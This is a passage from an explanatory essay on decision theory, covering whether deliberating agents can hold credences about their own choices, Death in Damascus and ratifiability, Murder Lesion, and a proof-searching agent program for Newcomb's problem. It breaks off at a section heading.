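He argues against Levi that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Similarly, if the woman thinks there is a 1% chance she will take the $5, the bet at $7.99 has an expected loss of 7 cents, so she should refuse it, and her betting rate is below 1.

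Levi replies that this changes the example. The woman was choosing among four combinations, each fully under her control, so she could not doubt whether she would do the second half of the one she chose. If she considers the bet by itself and wonders which bill she will take, she may well have a probability for her choice, but she is treating it as something that will happen to her rather than deliberating about it.

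Rabinowicz and Hájek are closer than they appear. Rabinowicz accepts that betting rates can't measure option credences, because the offer of a bet changes how likely the agent is to perform the act. He concludes that credences and betting rates can differ, not that the credences don't exist. Hájek gives the same answer, with an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. Such a bet couldn't measure the confidence he has now, even though he does have it.

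Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would reveal an option credence. The woman commits to a bet at a set price without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Since she can't tell which result she will profit from, the commitment gives her no new reason to take either bill. Suppose the bet pays $8 if she takes the $10, and her credence that she will take it is 0.9. The bet is then worth $7.20 to her. At a higher price she would lose on average as the buyer, and at a lower price as the seller. If she judges the commitment by the worse of the two roles, she will accept it only at $7.20, and dividing that price by the $8 payoff gives her credence of 0.9. Rabinowicz admits that people almost never know so little about what the other party wants, and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, would not give this result.

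Levi himself grants that an agent could have option credences without being incoherent. But he considers them useless if she can't use them to calculate expected values, so the remaining dispute is whether they have any use.

### What an option credence is good for

Spohn thought that the probabilities a person assigns to her own acts have no role in her decision. She considers what each act would lead to and how much she would like it, and then takes the act she likes most. This is clearly right when she chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, since $10 is more than $5 however likely she is to take it.

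Rabinowicz answers that a belief can be useless without being harmful. If a person had good evidence an hour ago that she would probably take the $10, and has learned nothing since, it would be odd for her to lose that opinion when she starts to deliberate. He adds that the opinion could save her effort, because she needn't think hard about an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to choose. She loses nothing by passing over the option if she thinks it unlikely because she compared it with the others earlier, but if she thinks so only out of habit, she may never find out that it has become the best one.

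Hájek argues that some theories of decision do need option credences. Leonard Savage's theory doesn't assign probabilities to acts, but Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory, taken at face value, divides by the probability of the act. Hájek and Rabinowicz both mention that one can avoid this by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. Frank Ramsey already thought in 1929 that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without any definite degree of belief in *p*.

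Option credences have a larger role in Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. A person starts with a probability for each option, uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities, and raises the probability of the options that look better than her present position. She repeats this until her probabilities stop changing. Hájek also cites Edward Elliott's more general point that a person can have an attitude even if it is useless in decisions. For example, most people can tell which of two events beyond their control they would prefer, although Savage's theory makes no use of that preference.

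Banning option credences also affects other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not have a probability for going to Iraq, he may not have one for her worrying either. The connection needn't be perfect. Suppose he thinks she is 90% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq, 10% likely if he goes to Italy, and 30% likely overall. The laws of probability then fix his credence in going to Iraq:

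(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

Spohn and Levi accept that the ban spreads in this way, and Levi applies it to Newcomb's problem. If the agent has a probability for each forecast, and for what she will do given each forecast, she has a probability for her own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. People who find the problem intelligible will probably count that conclusion against the strong thesis.

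### Evidence about oneself

Many people who accept the strong thesis do so because of what they think it means to be an agent. In the version of this idea that Jennie Louise sets out, I must suppose that I can act on reasons in order to deliberate, but to predict myself, I must see myself as an object pushed about by causes I don't control. Hájek replies that my friends predict my choices without thinking of me that way. They often succeed because they know my reasons, and I can predict myself on the same basis.

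Huw Price has argued that an agent has no evidence about her present choice from her own point of view. Hájek thinks she usually has more evidence than anyone else, because she remembers her past choices and can notice things nobody else can detect, such as a slight leaning towards red wine. Price has also suggested that her authority over her own actions overrides other people's evidence. Hájek thinks that would be a reason for the onlookers, not for the agent, to have no credence about what she will choose. His example is someone slowly choosing between two university jobs when one of the deans adds $10,000 to the salary. She may naturally think that she has become more likely to take that job, though she hasn't decided yet.

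In *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), a comment on Hájek's paper, Katia Vavova agrees that most arguments for the strong thesis are bad but thinks he has overlooked a real puzzle. She borrows an example from Berislav Marušić. A woman is thinking of running a marathon, which requires months of training, but she has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing she will succeed goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

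Vavova compares a woman whose record suggests a 30% chance of keeping to her training with a runner who trains reliably but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first woman controls whether she trains, while the runner can't control the lottery. If the first woman treats her 30% like lottery odds, Vavova argues, she is mistaken about what she controls and may fail as a result. She shouldn't ignore the figure either, because a smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try without support and fail for that reason. Vavova therefore thinks that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't rule it out. Vavova only sketches two possibilities, that the woman's confidence should be higher than her record suggests or that her record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds are.

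Her example doesn't count directly against Levi's view. Whether the woman keeps training depends on choices she will make on many later mornings, and Levi accepts that people can predict their later choices. In the example of the two bills, by contrast, the woman decides and acts at once.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, holds that option credences are necessary. Yang Liu and Huw Price (2019) examine his account in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce starts by distinguishing the belief "I will decide to take the $10" from the belief "it will rain". Believing that it will rain has no effect on the weather, but under the right conditions, becoming sure that she will decide to take the $10 makes a person decide to take it, so the belief provides its own evidence. She also believes that her decisions are effective, so that if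 she decides to take the $10, she will take it.

In Joyce's model, a person's confidence that she will decide on an act rises and falls with how good the act looks to her. The woman might start with a credence of 0.5 that she will decide to take each bill. As she sees that the $10 is worth more, her confidence that she will decide to take it grows, and when she becomes certain, she has made her decision. Her growing confidence would be wishful thinking if it had no influence on what she did.

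Joyce also holds that a free agent may set aside the evidence she had beforehand about what she would do. For example, a woman who has taken the smaller bill every day for a month doesn't have to expect to take it today. He adds that an agent must not use an act's probability to calculate its value. The probability helps to explain how the act comes about, but it doesn't help to justify it.

On this account, the certainty that worried Levi comes at the end of deliberation and is the decision itself, so it can't remove options that the woman has yet to consider. But she can't choose between the bills by asking which belief about her decision would be true, because whichever one she became sure of would come true. Believing that taking the $5 is best wouldn't make it so, since the $5 is worth less than the $10 whatever she believes. Only that comparison can give her a reason to settle on one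 belief about her decision rather than the other.

Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. When Levi denies that a deliberating agent can predict her act, he means prediction from ordinary evidence. Joyce counts her intention as a kind of belief, so for him she predicts her act by forming the intention. They agree that she doesn't form it by weighing evidence about what she is likely to do.

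### Looking through the question

Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of the strong thesis in *Heart of DARCness*, whose title uses Hájek's acronym for the thesis. They first answer the objection that credences can't just vanish and come back. They describe a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden to think it over. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, and there is no new figure to report yet. Similarly, a satellite navigation system has no current route for a few seconds while it recalculates. Anyone who needs time to update a belief will have such gaps, and deliberating is a way of updating beliefs about what one will do.

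This makes the gaps look harmless, but it doesn't show that a deliberator must have them, since somebody who thought faster would have shorter ones. For a deeper reason, Liu and Price turn to Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory for evidence about yourself. But if they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window, and so answer a question about your mind by answering one about the weather. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about yourself to the thing it concerns.

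The same holds for a choice. When the woman asks herself "which bill am I going to take?", she answers by considering which bill is better. Liu and Price illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He can decide about today and predict tomorrow. But if the owner asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it *this morning*, the second question only repeats the first while he is making up his mind. He could look for evidence in his past breakfasts, but then he would be predicting his choice instead of making it.

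Liu and Price concede that much depends on what we mean by "agent" and "credence". While the guest is still thinking, a phone that tracks his habits could calculate a probability that he will order toast. If we counted him and his phone as a single agent, that agent would have an option credence. Liu and Price answer that the phone isn't responsible for his decision, so it isn't part of the agent in the sense that matters. They also accept that he may remember an earlier prediction, and that we may call it a credence. They therefore defend the claim that a deliberator doesn't settle what to do by gathering evidence about herself, which is narrower than the claim that she can't have a probability for the act in her head at all.

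The woman with the two bills had compared them and was certain that she would choose rationally, so she concluded that she would take the $10. Without that certainty, the comparison still gives her sufficient reason to take the $10. She doesn't need to believe she is rational in order to decide, even if that belief is true and well supported.

### What the "if" of logic requires

Spurious counterfactuals threaten anyone who deliberates with material conditionals and already knows what she will do. Ramsey nevertheless thought material conditionals were the right ones for a deliberator. Liu and Price quote his view that "if I do *p*, *q* will result" amounts to "either not-*p* or *q*", with the difference that the agent can make *p* true or false herself. The economist Giacomo Bonanno defends a similar position in *The Material Conditional Is Sufficient to Model Deliberation* (2021). He models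 the agent's beliefs as a set of ways the world might be, each of which specifies what she does and what happens as a result. She believes a conditional if it is true in all of them.

Suppose the woman considers two situations possible. In one she takes the $5 and has $5, and in the other she takes the $10 and has $10. "If I take the $5, I get $5" is true in both, so she believes it. "If I take the $5, I get a million dollars" is true in the second situation, because there she doesn't take the $5, but it is false in the first, so she doesn't believe it. If the second situation is the actual one, the absurd conditional is true, but it doesn't mislead her, because she deliberates with the conditionals she believes.

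Suppose she becomes certain that she will take the $10. Only the second situation is left, so she believes every conditional that begins "if I take the $5", however absurd. The material conditional is therefore enough only if each of her options occurs in at least one situation that she considers possible. This is Levi's weak thesis, reached by a different argument. Levi wanted to leave the rule of choice something to exclude, whereas here she needs to keep her beliefs about the $5 sensible until she has finished comparing her options.

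She has to treat taking the $5 as possible, but that isn't enough. If she can imagine taking it only if somebody has hidden a $100 bill underneath, she will believe that taking it would bring her $105. The professor with the slashed tires made the same kind of mistake. She also has to consider situations in which she takes the $5 and everything else is as she believes it to be.

### Predicting an act and having a reason for it

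Much of this dispute conflates whether the deliberator may predict what she will do with whether her prediction can be a reason to do it. Rabinowicz, Hájek and Joyce allow her to predict her act, and Levi and Spohn do not, but the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a prediction. Philosophers agree much more widely that her prediction is not a reason for the act.

If the woman's probability of taking a bill affected how much she valued it, she could end up taking the smaller one. Suppose she added a bonus to each bill equal to $10 times her probability of taking it. If she were 80% sure that she would take the $5 bill, she would value it at $5 + $8 = $13 and the $10 bill at $10 + $2 = $12. She would then lean further towards the $5 bill, become surer that she would take it, and so increase its bonus. She would end up taking the $5 bill whenever her initial probability of taking it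 was above 75%, even though it was still worth less than the $10 bill.

Liu and Price trace the error to the order of the reasoning. While the woman is deliberating, her view of what she will do comes from her reasons, so it can't also be one of them. They note an apparent exception, in which a person does something because she said she would and wants to prove herself right. If the woman has announced that she will take the $5, and a friend has promised her $6 if her prediction comes true, then taking the $5 brings her $11 and she should take it. But her reason is the $6, which is a consequence of the act like any other. She would have the same reason if she had made the prediction as a joke and never believed it.

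A prediction can also affect a choice by changing what the agent should believe about her circumstances. If somebody else has prepared for the act she is likely to perform, learning that she is likely to perform it gives her evidence about what she will find when she does.

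## A choice that looks worse once you expect to make it

In Death in Damascus, a decision problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, someone who means the agent harm has prepared for his choice. A man in Damascus runs into Death, who looks surprised and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, dates early versions of the story to the ninth century or before.

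Gibbard and Harper added details that make the story a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book that lists a city, and the man dies if and only if he is in that city at the appointed time. The entry is based on a highly reliable prediction made weeks earlier. The man knows all this and has to decide where to be tomorrow.

Suppose that surviving is worth 1 to him and dying 0, that the journey to Aleppo costs 0.1 whether or not he survives, and that the prediction is perfect. Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. (Levi would not let him have such a credence while he deliberates, but the problem depends on it.) Since the book always names the city he goes to, x is also his probability that it names Aleppo. In a causal evaluation, nothing he does now can change the book, so he uses the same probability for both options:

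U(Aleppo) = (1 − x) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 − x

U(Damascus) = x × 1 = x

| Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Aleppo |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Neither |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Damascus |

Suppose he starts at x = 0.2. He thinks he will probably stay at home, so Death is probably waiting in Damascus, and Aleppo looks much better. He has formed an optimality belief by comparing both options, but he usually acts on such beliefs, so he should now expect to go to Aleppo. If x rises to 0.9, Death is probably waiting in Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. He has lost his first optimality belief because he expected to act on it. The woman choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill doesn't have this problem, because the $10 bill is worth $10 however sure she is that she will take it.

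An evidential evaluation consistently favors his staying in Damascus. If he goes to Aleppo, he is certain to die and to have paid for the journey, which is worth −0.1. If he stays, he is certain to die without paying, which is worth 0. A causal theorist will object that once the man is sure he is staying, he is also sure that Death is in Damascus and that he would survive by leaving.

### Ratifiable options

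Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for this problem. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility once the agent is sure she will take it. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option. If he is sure of going to Aleppo, x = 1, so Aleppo is worth −0.1 and Damascus is worth 1. If he is sure of staying, x = 0, so Damascus is worth 0 and Aleppo is worth 0.9.

In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who is sure she will take only the opaque box expects it to hold the million, so by her own lights she would get $1,000 more by taking both. If she is sure she will take both, she expects the opaque box to be empty, and taking it alone would get her nothing instead of $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey introduced the ratifiability test to make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory in this problem,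 and later conceded that it doesn't make them agree in every problem. Causal theorists then adopted the test for their own theory. It also limits which policies some learning agents can settle on.

Jeffrey's definition concerns a final *decision* to act, and a decision can fail to produce the act. Driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but deciding to do so may be a bad idea because the water could swamp the car. Paul Weirich and Harper therefore defined ratifiability by supposing that the agent performs the act. The two definitions give the same result for the man in Damascus if he reliably does what he decides to do.

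Harper thought that the man should toss a coin. Suppose the journey is free, and Death can foresee that the man will toss a coin but not how it will land. If the man decides to toss it, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so the man has a 50% chance of survival whether he follows the coin or goes straight to either city. Tossing the coin is therefore ratifiable. Armendt warns against solving a problem by adding an option to it. Weirich ruled out the coin in his version of the case by stipulating that Death notices any such device and comes for the man wherever he is.

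### Deliberating until the values stop moving

In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the man keeps shifting his credence towards whichever city looks better than his present position. Skyrms calls that position the status quo, and its value is the average of the two expected utilities, weighted by the man's credences. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a simple rule for these shifts:

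new credence in an option = old credence × (utility of the option / value of the status quo)

At x = 0.2, the status quo is worth 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. The man's new credence in going to Aleppo is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 / 0.3, or about 0.467. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
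| 2 | 0.448 | 0.452 | 0.448 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

His credence overshoots, comes back and settles at 0.45. Neither option is then better than the status quo, so he has no reason to change his credence further. This equilibrium is stable, because if his credence drifted above 0.45, Damascus would look better and he would lower it again.

Armendt notes that the man's path to equilibrium depends on his rule for adjusting his credence. If he adjusts it continuously, he approaches the equilibrium without swinging back and forth. If he adjusts it in steps, he may swing between the cities for some time, and he is sure to settle only if his adjustments get smaller. With more than two options, some rules have no stable equilibrium. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, deliberation moves only toward taking both boxes. As the agent grows surer that she will take both, she grows surer that the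 opaque box is empty, but taking one box never looks better than taking both.

### When an evaluation is fit to act on

The man could stop deliberating at the start, when Aleppo looks best, and go there. Joyce argues that this would be a misuse of causal decision theory. The man should always evaluate his options by his current beliefs, but he should not act on an evaluation until it meets two further conditions.

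Joyce calls one of them Full Information, which requires the agent's beliefs to include all the available evidence relevant to what her acts would cause. Her own leanings are usually irrelevant, but they matter in the Damascus case because the man's preference for Aleppo is evidence that he will go there, and so that Death will be there too. When he first compares the cities, his credence of 0.2 doesn't yet reflect that preference.

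The other condition is that the agent could accept the evaluation and still be confident that she will do what it ranks best. Aleppo looks best only while x is below 0.45, so the man can prefer Aleppo only while he thinks he probably won't go. Levi held that a deliberator may not assume that she will choose rationally, but Joyce holds that she may act only if she *could* believe this.

The man meets both conditions only at x = 0.45, where the two cities have equal expected utility. Learning that they are equal gives him no reason to lean further towards either. He can also be certain of choosing an option with the highest expected utility, because both options have it.

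In the earlier cases, the agent could in principle finish evaluating the options and then choose. The man in Damascus can't, because each comparison changes how he expects to choose, and with it his evidence about what Death has planned. Thinking faster wouldn't help. He could use algebra to skip the steps, setting 0.9 − x equal to x to get 0.45, and Joyce himself regards talk of deliberation as a crutch for describing the equilibrium. But x is his own credence about what he will do, so he can work out the values of the two cities only together with the result of his deliberation. That result is a tie, so he never gets a stable optimality belief.

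### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan offered Murder Lesion in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. In Joyce's version, you have a gun aimed at King Alfred. If you shoot and kill him, a golden age follows, worth 10. If you shoot and miss, he has you tortured, worth −10. If you refrain, things go on as before, worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot. In your group, 30% of people have the lesion.

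Your initial probability of shooting is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. If you shoot, you have the lesion with probability 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75. If you refrain, you have it with probability 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125.

Shooting is worth 10 − 20 × P(lesion). At the initial probability of 0.3, it is worth 4, which beats refraining. But once you are sure you will shoot, shooting is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and you would rather refrain. If you are instead sure you will refrain, shooting is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and you would rather shoot, so neither option is ratifiable.

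Egan argues that causal decision theory endorses shooting, and that shooting is plainly irrational because you should expect to miss. Armendt replies that Egan combines evaluations from two moments. Shooting is best by your initial beliefs, when you think you probably lack the lesion. By the time you expect to miss, your beliefs have changed, and the causal evaluation favours refraining. Armendt suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping deliberation after one step. At the next step you would notice that people who refrain mostly lack the lesion, so your shot would probably have hit.

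Egan's principle is that you should not choose an option when you confidently expect it to have a worse outcome than the alternative. This forbids going to either city in Death in Damascus, so the principle can't be right as it stands if there is always something rational to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arif Ahmed similarly argues that Egan's analysis condemns every option in some other problems. Bales (2020) responds differently in *Intentions and instability*, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions.

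Tossing a coin helped in Damascus, but it doesn't help here. If you let a fair coin decide whether you shoot, your choice to toss it needn't be evidence about your brain, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.3. Shooting is then worth 4, refraining 0 and tossing the coin 2, so you would do better to shoot outright.

Deliberation settles where shooting and refraining are both worth 0, which requires P(lesion) = 0.5. How likely you then think you are to shoot depends on what you hold fixed as your leanings change, and Joyce describes two ways of doing it:

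| What you hold fixed | P(lesion) at equilibrium | P(shoot) at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly shooting or refraining indicates the lesion (0.75 and 0.125) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| How often people with and without the lesion shoot (0.7 and 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If you reason in the way that leads to 0.6, you treat your leaning as evidence that you are more likely to shoot than most people are, with or without the lesion. If you reason in the way that leads to 0.4, you assume that you are like most people, so you still think your chance of shooting would be 10% if you lacked the lesion, however inclined you feel to shoot. Joyce tends to favour the second way because it treats the act as partly an effect of the lesion, but admits to having no decisive argument for it. Which way you reason determines whether you end up leaning towards shooting or refraining.

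### What to do at the point of indifference

At equilibrium, the man in Damascus still has to choose a city. Joyce holds that he may simply pick one, and needn't think it is better than the other. His credence of 0.45 then measures how strongly he is motivated to go to Aleppo after taking everything into account, and is no longer a plain prediction. Similarly, you may shoot Alfred or refrain, although on the figures Joyce prefers you will lean towards refraining.

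Whichever city the man picks, he will wish he had picked the other as soon as he is sure of his choice. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. In his theory, the man must be at equilibrium when he decides, and he then performs a mixture of going and staying. Joyce accepts the regret. A rule against choosing what you know you will regret may be sensible when some option avoids regret, but here no option does.

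Armendt thinks the man doesn't have to reach the equilibrium. Thinking takes time, and if the last camel is about to leave, he may reasonably act on his current evaluation. If he does have time to think, and sees that his thoughts are going in circles, he can pick without calculating the equilibrium.

Picking is harder to accept when the two outcomes are very unequal. In *Ah, sh, push it!*, Schwarz discusses a case from Reed Richter's papers of the 1980s. You and another person sit in separate rooms, each with a button. If you both push, you each get €10. If exactly one of you pushes, you each get €100. If neither pushes, you each lose €1,000. Schwarz adds that the other person is an atom-for-atom copy of you in an identical room, in a deterministic universe, so you will both do the same thing.

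Let q be your credence that you will push, which is also your credence that the copy will. In a causal evaluation, pushing is worth 10q + 100(1 − q) euros, and not pushing is worth 100q − 1,000(1 − q). Both are worth about €17 when q is about 0.92, so at that equilibrium you should be indifferent. Yet if you push you are certain to gain €10, and if you don't you are certain to lose €1,000.

It seems clear that you ought to push. In a comment on the post, Richter imagined a pair who have played this game 1,000 times for a living and have always pushed. They can surely be confident that they will push again, and he thought anyone who accepts that has given up causal decision theory as an account of rational choice. Schwarz replied that nobody can be both confident and fully reflective here, because anyone who is sure of pushing is sure that not pushing would pay €90 more. He still agreed that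 there is something bad about a theory on which it makes no difference what you finally do, and said he wished he had a better answer.

### Problems without an equilibrium

Skyrms could prove that every decision problem has an equilibrium because he valued indecision as a weighted average of the options' values. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, points out that indecision can be worth less than that. Suppose again that the journey is free and that the man is evenly undecided, so the average is 0.5. If Death can also foresee how his indecision will resolve, and so knows which city he will end up in, then remaining undecided means certain death and is worth 0. The man doesn't know where Death is, so deciding firmly on Aleppo looks worth 0.5. He would rather decide than stay undecided, but whichever city he decides on, he would rather be in the other, so the problem has no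 equilibrium.

In a sharper version, Death always foresees the outcome of indecision but foresees firm decisions only 60% of the time. A firm decision then gives the man a 40% chance of survival, and indecision gives him none. Schwarz is tempted to say that the man should decide firmly on either city, even though neither decision is ratifiable, since the objection to one applies equally to the other. But he isn't sure whether that is right, or whether everything the man can do is irrational, decision theory has no answer for him, or it is indeterminate what he may do.

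Dmitri Gallow, another decision theorist, replied in the comments that an equilibrium always exists, however one lists the options. If being undecided counts as an option, the agent in equilibrium gives it a credence of 0 and gives each city a credence of one half. But an agent in that state is undecided, so the theory both requires and forbids indecision. Gallow concludes that indecision should not count as an option. Schwarz agrees, but thinks that a theory which allows an agent to end up undecided must still take into account what he will lose by being undecided.

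Schwarz also describes a problem in which a ratifiable option looks terrible. The man can now also go to Homs, where a god tortures anyone who arrives. The predictor is another god, Dionysos. If Dionysos has predicted that the man will go to Aleppo or Damascus, he will make a mild nuisance of himself in that city. If he has predicted Homs, he will poison the air in the other two cities.

| | Dionysos predicted Aleppo | Dionysos predicted Damascus | Dionysos predicted Homs |
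|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Once the man is sure he will go to Homs, he expects poisoned air elsewhere, so going to Homs is the only ratifiable option of the three. Most people would think him crazy to choose torture over a nuisance. He could defend his choice as people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem do, by saying that the gas is already in place and he is making the best of it. Schwarz leaves open whether to accept this defence or to let the man choose an option that isn't ratifiable.

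### Harper's rule and its rivals

A problem can also have several ratifiable options. Harper proposed that the agent discard the unratifiable options and take whichever of the rest has the highest expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, tests this rule on Skyrms's Nice Demon problem. Put in terms of money, a reliable predictor puts $1 in the left-hand box if he predicts you will take the left, and $2 in the right-hand box if he predicts you will take the right. Both options are ratifiable, since whichever box you are sure of taking is the one with money in it.

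Suppose that just before you choose, you are 80% confident that you will go left. The left-hand box is then worth $0.80 to you and the right-hand box $0.40, so by Harper's rule you go left and get $1. Your belief that left is best is well supported, since the predictor has probably foreseen your choice. But you may have leaned left only out of habit. If your credence in going left had started below two thirds, the same reasoning would have supported going right, and you would have got $2. Expecting to act on an optimality belief undermines it in Damascus but confirms it here, even when the other belief would have earned you more.

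Weirich objects that Harper's rule relies on expected utilities that are out of date by the time the agent decides, because they leave out what the decision reveals. He grants that going left may be plausible for someone whose thinking takes time, but not for an ideal agent who thinks instantly. He also objects that the rule gives no recommendation in Death in Damascus unless the man can toss a coin. Harper considered such cases pathological and thought a rule needn't cover them.

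Weirich proposes a rule that covers both problems. It eliminates an option if, supposing the agent takes it, some other option looks better and no chain of similar comparisons leads back to it. Among the remaining options, the agent takes the one with the best prospects given that she takes it. In Damascus, the comparisons lead from each city to the other and back, so both options remain, and the man stays at home because 0 is more than −0.1. By the same rule, you take the right-hand box from the Nice Demon and push Richter's button. In Newcomb's problem, the rule eliminates taking one box, because taking both looks better and no comparison leads back to taking one.

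The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival proposal by Gallow and David Barnett for choices between two options. They measure how far each option falls short of the other once the agent is sure of taking it, and prefer the one with the smaller shortfall. In Damascus, going to Aleppo falls short by 1.1 and staying by 0.9, so they also prefer staying. In Murder Lesion, shooting falls short by 5 given that you shoot, and refraining falls short by 7.5 given that you refrain, so they prefer shooting. The rule from Weirich instead compares −5 for shooting with 0 for refraining, and so favours refraining.

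## A program that chooses by proving what each action yields

The man in Damascus had trouble comparing two cities because the value of each depended on how likely he thought he was to go there. A program can compare actions without assigning probabilities to which one it will take. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote about decision theory on LessWrong, described a program that does this by proving theorems about what each action leads to, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He built on ideas from Nesov, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum.

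Slepnev's model has two deterministic programs. The agent program returns a number that stands for an action. The world program calls the agent program, computes the outcome, and returns the resulting utility. The agent program can read the source code of both. He wanted an agent program that would make the world program return as high a utility as possible, even though the agent program's author wouldn't know beforehand which world program would call it.

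The world program takes no input, so its code already fixes the number it returns, and it isn't obvious that the agent has anything left to choose. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, replies that the agent program may be unable to work out that number from the code. It usually can't infer whether the statement "the agent returns 1" is true either, but it can make the statement true by returning 1, and then whatever follows from the statement is also true.

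### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. The agent program returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. The world program has three steps:

1. It puts $1,000 in the transparent box.
2. It runs the agent program as a prediction. If the result is 2, it leaves the opaque box empty. Otherwise it puts $1,000,000 there.
3. It runs the agent program again as the actual choice. If the result is 2, it returns the contents of both boxes. Otherwise it returns the contents of the opaque box.

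The prediction is always right, because both runs use the same program.

The agent program searches through all proofs up to a fixed length in a system such as PA. It collects every theorem of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u", where the "if" is the material conditional. When the search ends, it returns the action from the theorem with the largest u, or a default action if it found no such theorem. It always finishes, because there are only finitely many proofs up to a given length and it never runs itself.

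Two of these theorems are easy to prove here. If the agent returns 1, the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and the agent takes only that box, so the world returns 1,000,000. If the agent returns 2, the opaque box is empty and the agent takes both, so the world returns 1,000. Neither proof requires examining the agent's code. The agent returns 1 and gets $1,000,000.

A commenter suggested a simpler method, in which the agent program replaces each call to itself with the number 1, runs the world program, does the same with the number 2, and returns whichever number gave more. That works in this example, but it can fail when the predictor's code differs from the agent's. Nesov considers a world program in which a second program makes the prediction, and this program always returns the same number as the agent program but doesn't resemble it. If the agent program replaces only the call it recognizes,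 the prediction stays the same for both actions, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better, as in the causal evaluation. The agent program and the predictor then both return 2, and the world program returns 1,000. Slepnev's program can avoid this if it can prove that the two programs return the same number, because the two original theorems then follow.

Slepnev limits his claim to worlds that respond only to what the agent program returns. A world program that can inspect the agent's code or measure its running time can single out any particular agent program and penalize it, so no agent program does well in every such world.

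### How the winning conditional comes true

The agent program returns 1, so "the agent returns 2" is false, and the conditional about taking both boxes is true whatever number it contains. The conditional about taking one box has a true antecedent. PA proves this conditional, and everything PA proves is true, so the world program returns 1,000,000.

The agent program makes the conditional's antecedent true by acting on the conditional, so it doesn't need to predict its choice first. The money-optimizer also supposed that it took an action and drew a conclusion about the action's value, but it relied on a premise about its own good judgment. Slepnev's program derives the value from the world program's code.

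Slepnev offered this as an account of the word "could". His program compares the consequences of several actions, although only one of them is logically possible. It can read all of its own code, but it never proves that the other actions are impossible.

Another commenter pointed out that the argument establishes little about the rejected action. Suppose the search finds "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 5" and "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 1,000". The agent will return 2 and get 1,000, but this doesn't show that it *would have* got 5 by returning 1. In Slepnev's model, that claim has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found the first theorem.

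The same commenter showed why an agent can choose badly even when its conditionals are true. Suppose the world returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Instead of searching for proofs, the agent relies on a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. The function assigns probabilities near 1 to two conditionals, "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1" and "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 5". An agent that acts on them returns 2 and gets 5, when returning 1 would have given it 1,000. Both conditionals are then true, the first because the agent didn't return 1 and the second because the world did return 5. A reply in the thread suggested that the difference between truth and provability is central to decision theory.

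Slepnev's program requires a proof of what each action yields. In this world, it can easily prove that returning 1 yields 1,000. It could also prove that returning 1 yields only 1 if it first proved that it doesn't return 1, so the outcome depends on whether it can prove that it doesn't return 1.

### Why the losing action has only one provable value

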